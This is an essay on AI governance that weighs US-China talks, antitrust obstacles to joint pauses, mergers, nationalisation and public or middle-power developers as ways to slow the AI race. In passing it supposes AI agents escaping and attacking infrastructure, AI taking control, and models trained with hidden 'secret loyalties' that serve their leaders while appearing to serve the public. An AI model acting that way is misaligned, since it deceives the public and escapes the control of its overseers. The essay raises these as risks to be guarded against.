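The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety but have not agreed on any limits. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

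In statements quoted by ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the two governments' talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference hardly matters for talks, but a treaty would need a shared definition of what it covers.

An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese infrastructure, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked deliberately. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating, if they believed it. The channel doesn't require either country to slow its AI development or reveal much about it, which is probably why the idea was easy to accept.

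The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described preparations for the two countries' leaders to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Stephen Wu, an investor, said a hotline's value would depend on what counted as an incident and who answered the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to hold talks. But a country sure of its lead may also see less reason to accept limits.

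Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes two larger forums: a G7 summit at which AI executives joined the leaders, and a UN dialogue in July open to all 193 member states. These meetings can give other countries a voice, but they cannot make up for disagreement between the United States and China, the two states with the most advanced AI.

The US government has asked developers for more cooperation but has not required them to slow down. In June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have asked for 90 days.

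### How antitrust law limits agreements between companies

American companies may also have avoided common limits because agreeing to them could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat some kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. A promise by several companies to stop developing and releasing products looks like a limit on output.

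A safety argument might not help even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings less safe. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. AI companies could argue that their case is different, since a catastrophe would harm people who never bought their products. But they would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

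The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme and considers a law that would require developers to stop.

| How the pause works | Commitment to rivals | Antitrust risk |
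|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | None | Low |
| Each company has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Indirect | Moderate |
| Companies formally agree to pause | Direct | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A law requires companies to pause | None needed | Largely removed |

A pause is more likely to work if companies promise to take part, notify each other of dangerous results and punish anyone who cheats, but these features would also help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement. The companies have so far kept mostly to unilateral pauses, statements about what they might do if others acted, and an accord that does not limit development, all of which carry much less legal risk. Legal risk cannot fully explain this, because Zuckerberg was not convinced that the industry needed to slow down.

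Existing antitrust exemptions protect only part of what companies would need to do. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities face ordinary rather than triple damages. The Act could cover a shared laboratory for safety research. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, and restricting such research is the main purpose of a pacing agreement. Holland & Knight therefore thinks companies should involve the government and that new legislation may be necessary.

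Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. Felstead opposes a general exemption but supports a narrow one with conditions that prevent companies from using it for ordinary collusion. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, which gives them a chance to explain when safety agreements are acceptable.

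The conflict with antitrust law is harder to resolve when only a few companies are at the frontier. A pact between three leading developers could slow the whole frontier, which could also deprive customers of better products. If ten companies were equally advanced, a pact between three would do less harm to competition but also less for safety. Having few companies may make an agreement easier to negotiate, but it also gives the authorities more reason to be suspicious of it.

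### Do safety agreements protect incumbents?

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel because Anthropic could afford the required controls and evaluators but new companies could not. It also mentions open-source models as a possible long-term threat to companies with closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a similar complaint in the Freedom Bunker article and asks who would control the officials with the power to stop AI development.

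The cost argument is right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. Controls and audits that cost $50 million a year would take 0.25% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but half of revenue at one that earns $100 million. Amodei replies that the law should apply only to frontier companies. This would protect most small businesses, but a young company with little revenue and a very capable model would still have to pay, just as it became a serious competitor.

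A slower pace does not necessarily help incumbents. If the rules apply only at the frontier, companies behind it can continue at full speed and catch up. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, covers only models that advance the frontier. The cartel charge would be stronger if a law held every company to the same pace, which would preserve the leaders' advantage, or made it hard for newcomers to get chips or publish their models.

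Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection, that Anthropic proposed a slower pace while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection applies more to the accord, under which companies choose their own auditors, than to a law that gives the final decision to a public agency.

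A rule can be necessary even if incumbents profit from it. DuPont expected to sell substitutes at higher prices after the CFC phase-out, but the phase-out still protected the ozone layer. The details of an AI agreement are better evidence of its purpose than who profits from it. A limit that an independent agency sets, publishes and regularly reviews would be harder to use as cover for a cartel than one the leading companies set in private.

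### How much a small group achieved

The leaders of three rival companies publicly supported pacing within hours of Amodei's essay, and six companies signed an accord with the US government less than three weeks later. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a small group can agree quickly, because the companies agreed to monitor and audit themselves, which several of them already did to some extent. The five naval powers of 1921 needed almost three months to reach an agreement, but it required them to stop building most battleships.

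The Seoul commitments are another reason not to attribute the 2026 accord to the small number of companies involved. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. The six companies that signed the 2026 accord made no such promise. The larger group may have found a strict condition easier to accept because the danger still seemed distant. By 2026 the companies had seen their models attack other organisations, and a promise to stop might have cost them money within months.

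Individual companies made all the decisions that slowed development. OpenAI and Anthropic did not need anyone's agreement to pause, and nobody could make them pause for longer. Collective declarations may still have helped, for example by making it easier for a leader to explain a delay to employees and investors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that when one company convincingly commits to safety, another will delay as well, but there is no sign yet that one company's delay has persuaded another to do so.

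The company leaders also asked for more than their governments would give. A common limit would require the US government to pass a law or grant an antitrust waiver, and the Trump administration preferred a voluntary accord. Trump and Xi have not agreed on a limit either, although only two states were involved. Chinese developers therefore remain outside any arrangement to slow down, and their leading open-weight models trail the frontier by months rather than years.

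## Proposals to change the number of developers

If the existing developers cannot agree on a limit, governments could change the number of developers by approving mergers, putting private projects under public control or paying for new ones. A company can also stop competing and help a rival. Having fewer developers usually reduces the pressure to hurry but gives more power to those that remain. Adding developers spreads that power, but each one is another party that must consent to an agreement.

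### Mergers

The race models mostly support mergers. In Gan's calibration, going from four labs to three lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, and going from three to two lowers it by another 22. A single merger in a crowded industry may therefore achieve little. Gan also assumes that when a lab disappears, so does its compute, whereas a merged company would keep both companies' chips. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to that case because it has a fixed pool of resources, and it also supports having fewer firms.

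Their model suggests that the order of government actions matters, because extra money or chips make AGI safer only if the number of firms is below the model's critical market size. A government that subsidised ten competing firms would mostly be paying for a faster race. If it first reduced their number and then supported the remaining firms, those firms could pursue both safety and speed. In a UChicago Harris (2026) article, Dziuda describes this combination as an alternative to simply taxing or restricting resources.

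A limit on compute has the opposite effect, so a government that imposed one and also approved mergers might undo part of the benefit. Nobody has estimated the critical size for real AI companies, so regulators could not tell which policy suits today's industry. Extra resources would also speed up AGI and leave less time to pass laws or negotiate with other countries.

Mergers between leading companies would be subject to antitrust law. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the non-profit that controls OpenAI to give the state at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

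Even a completed merger might not reduce the number of developers for long. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar et al., 2024) points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. High profits would therefore tend to attract a new competitor unless the government kept it out.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

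OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

If only two developers were racing, combining them would end the race. The leader would no longer have to hurry, and it could use the other company's staff and chips for safety work. If there were three developers and two combined, the leader would still have a competitor, although its stronger position might let it take more care.

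The promise is hard to apply when developers are closely matched. If a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI probably has a similar chance and may think that it will get there first. OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival was careful enough, and persuade its investors to give up the rewards of being first.

It is unclear how much of the promise remains. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it, and *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August 2026, and the agreement with California requires it to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from critics of OpenAI's restructuring, also lists the promise among those that survived. However,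 the agreement does not specify who decides whether a rival qualifies, so other developers have little reason to count on OpenAI's help.

Altman's principles contain a weaker idea. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That would be closer to a joint pause and would leave the number of developers unchanged.

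### One Western project

A more drastic proposal is to combine AGI development in the United States and allied countries into a single project, probably in close partnership with the US government. Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to a post on SoylentNews, although he did not think nationalisation was very likely. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for nationalisation outright. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it, and observes that every major technological revolution has led to calls for central control. This history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

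In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies, but that a gradual nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, government contracts and national-security vetoes. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Such measures give a government influence without reducing the number of competing companies.

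The case for a single project starts from competition among American companies. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, three American companies accept government security staff but keep racing, because any that slowed down would lose to the other two. Similarly, a real company acting alone can slow down only by its lead over the next American company, often a matter of weeks, without falling behind. A single project could use the whole American lead over China, which is roughly seven months.

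Pooling chips might also lengthen that lead. If it grew from seven months to ten, the project could stop for ten months before a Chinese competitor working at full speed caught up. But if China responded by combining its own projects and gained four months, the American lead would be six months, one less than before the merger.

Forethought considers such a response likely and gives other reasons why the lead might not grow. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. American leaders might also find it politically harder to use the lead for a pause if they had created the project to beat China.

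The effect on security is uncertain for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to spend and better access to government expertise. It would also be a more tempting target, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies had, it could be more exposed than they were. A thief who copied the model would eliminate much of the lead the project was meant to protect.

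Forethought expects that merging Western developers into one project would reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

Hadshar and co-authors conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power. Their confidence is low, and they warn against being very confident that centralisation would be good. One reason for their conclusion is that they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. To see why this estimate matters, suppose that a single project would reduce the risk of AI taking control by a quarter but add 5 percentage points to the risk of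 a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of AI taking control is 8%, the project reduces it by only 2 points, but if the risk is 40%, the reduction is 10 points. In this example, centralisation is worthwhile when the risk of AI taking control is above 20%.

They also thought that regulating racing between Western companies was fairly feasible. Two years later, the United States has a voluntary accord that doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. This weakens their case for keeping several projects, although Congress could still pass a law that sets a limit.

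### From many companies to two states

If the United States and China each combined their AI companies into one government-backed project, two developers would compete instead of many. An agreement would then need only two signatures, and each government could order its own project to comply without changing antitrust law. Inspectors would deal with two organisations instead of a dozen, although they might have just as many data centres to check.

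But the two parties would be rival states, and concern about relative gains is usually strongest between two rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could pause in 2026 without any government conceding anything, whereas a state that paused its national project would be choosing to let its main adversary catch up.

Secrecy would probably increase too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research and for the public to debate the risks. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In a mathematical model by RAND, states weigh the advantage of being first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war, and their incentives still favour acceleration.

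Neither work shows that mergers would make this rivalry worse, since the two countries already compete while their companies remain separate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that fear of a rival's dominance is as good a reason for an agreement as for a race, because an agreement holds the rival back too. This argument is stronger when there are only two projects, as long as each side can check what the other is doing.

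A government project could make such checks harder. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would help separate military from civilian uses. This separation would be difficult inside a single national project that served both the armed forces and ordinary customers, and inspectors would probably see military secrets whatever they came to check.

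Whether merging a country's AI companies would make a safety agreement easier depends on the main obstacle to agreement. Merging them removes much of the problem if each company mainly fears its domestic competitors. It helps less if the main obstacle is distrust between the US and Chinese governments, and it may make that distrust worse.

### Power in fewer hands

A dispute in early 2026 suggests what a country could lose by having only one developer. Desmarais reports that Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted access to its AI for military use. The administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models, while OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. Competition made Anthropic's refusal less effective, because the government could turn to another supplier. But Anthropic still had other customers, and some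 users left ChatGPT for Anthropic's product in protest. A single project that depended on the government could hardly have refused.

Forethought worries most that a single project could lead to a coup. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep up, so others soon get similar abilities. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and a small group that controlled them might be able to overpower everyone else. The project's leaders could also train its AI to have *secret loyalties*, so that it appeared to serve the public but actually served the leaders. With no comparable project elsewhere, few outsiders would have the skill or the motive to discover this.

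Ordinary mistakes would be harder to discover for the same reason. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of overlooking a catastrophic flaw in its model. A single project then has a 10% chance of disaster. Three developers produce three models that may be flawed, but each developer can examine the other two's work. If each examiner independently finds half of the flaws, the chance that at least one flawed model goes undetected is 7%. If each finds only a quarter, it is 16%. Rivals therefore have to be quite good at finding each other's mistakes to offset the risk from the extra models, and they cannot examine models that a company keeps private.

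Centralisation might also leave people and businesses outside the project with much weaker AI, because a project without competitors has little reason to sell good systems cheaply.

### Checks and licensed access

Supporters of a single project can reply that its rules could prevent most of this. The project could train and test models but leave private companies to adapt them and compete to sell them. It could publish its risk assessments, and the law could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

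OpenAI already has an internal check of this kind. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, a safety committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own risk limits. But the agreement requires only two members of the non-profit's board, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, so the people overseeing the company can be largely the same people who run it.

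Forethought doubts that written rules would hold once a project had enormous power. A competing company must keep selling its products to survive, but a monopoly that sells access because of a policy can change the policy. This objection seems right after a decisive breakthrough. Before that, courts, legislators and employees could still resist, especially if outside companies already had good models.

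*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes spreading ownership instead. In one version, a single publicly traded corporation develops AGI, and in another, several do. If people in many countries held shares, they would profit no matter who built AGI, which could reduce hostility and therefore the pressure to race. But foreign shareholders have little influence over how the technology is used, and the host government could freeze their shares in a crisis.

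A government could also limit the leader's power while several developers remain. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models near the frontier, or to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the *effective compute* of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold a year, buyers would be about a year behind. The weights rule would change little today, because the leading companies are much closer together than that. If one of them gained a larger lead, the rule would keep its competitors in the race, so a measure meant to prevent concentrated power could also bring back some of the pressure to hurry.

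Forethought also suggests keeping the companies separate but requiring each to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. This would give one authority control over the pace of development without giving it the models, much like the common rule in Gan's model. The authority would need enough expertise to resist the companies it supervised. Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each.

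### A project by middle powers

Some proposals would add a developer. Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers" to build frontier AI together. They use the term for countries with strong research but too little money or compute to reach the frontier alone. They think these countries must otherwise either rely on American or Chinese AI, which the supplier can cut off, or avoid it and see their economies and armed forces fall behind.

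A cut-off has already happened. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest models, which forced the company to disable both.

The partnership would have a few core facilities, and its members would share the costs, perhaps in proportion to their means, as members of the physics laboratory CERN do. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences in return. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers, so it could move faster than most international bodies.

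The partnership's main difficulty is scale. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading compute cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip is counted as one H100, 500,000 chips would equal almost half of American capacity in October 2025. But if American capacity doubled every nine months, it would reach about 8 million H100s by the end of 2027, and the European chips would equal 6% of that. Newer chips are more powerful than an H100, so the share could be a few times higher. The partnership would therefore have to concentrate on better methods and on reliable AI for demanding customers, as Abecassis and colleagues recommend.

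They are more hopeful about staff because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who left their home countries long ago, so it measures how many the project could try to recruit rather than how many would join.

The partnership would give its members more influence over safety coordination and make it harder for the United States and China to set rules alone. A project that put safety first might attract researchers and push other developers to prioritize safety too. Because the members would have different interests, one government would also find it harder to misuse the technology secretly.

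The same success would complicate an agreement. The two leading states would have to take the partnership seriously only once it was close to the frontier, and by then it would be a third rival whose consent they needed. Abecassis and colleagues urge governments to act quickly before the frontier moves out of reach, which is itself an argument for speed. The project would also rely on American chips, at least at first, so the United States could slow it down or supply chips only if it kept to an agreement.

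### A cautious public developer

A government could instead fund a developer whose purpose is safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra competitors usually make the race they model more dangerous, but that "cautious public entry" can improve outcomes in some circumstances. A careful newcomer might reach AGI first and build it more safely, and its caution might encourage private firms to slow down. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach.

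Whether adding a public developer reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how private firms respond. Suppose private firms are certain to build AGI first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A public developer then enters with a 20% chance of building it first and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. If the private firms behave as before, the total risk falls to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If they hurry to stay ahead and their own risk rises to 25%, the total is 21%, slightly higher than the original 20%. The public developer reduces the total risk only if the private firms' risk stays below about 24%.

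A public developer would need chips and researchers on the scale of the leading companies, because one with almost no chance of winning would barely change these numbers. Its caution would also depend on the government that paid for it. If a foreign rival took the lead, that government could order its developer to catch up, which would add a well-funded competitor to the race.
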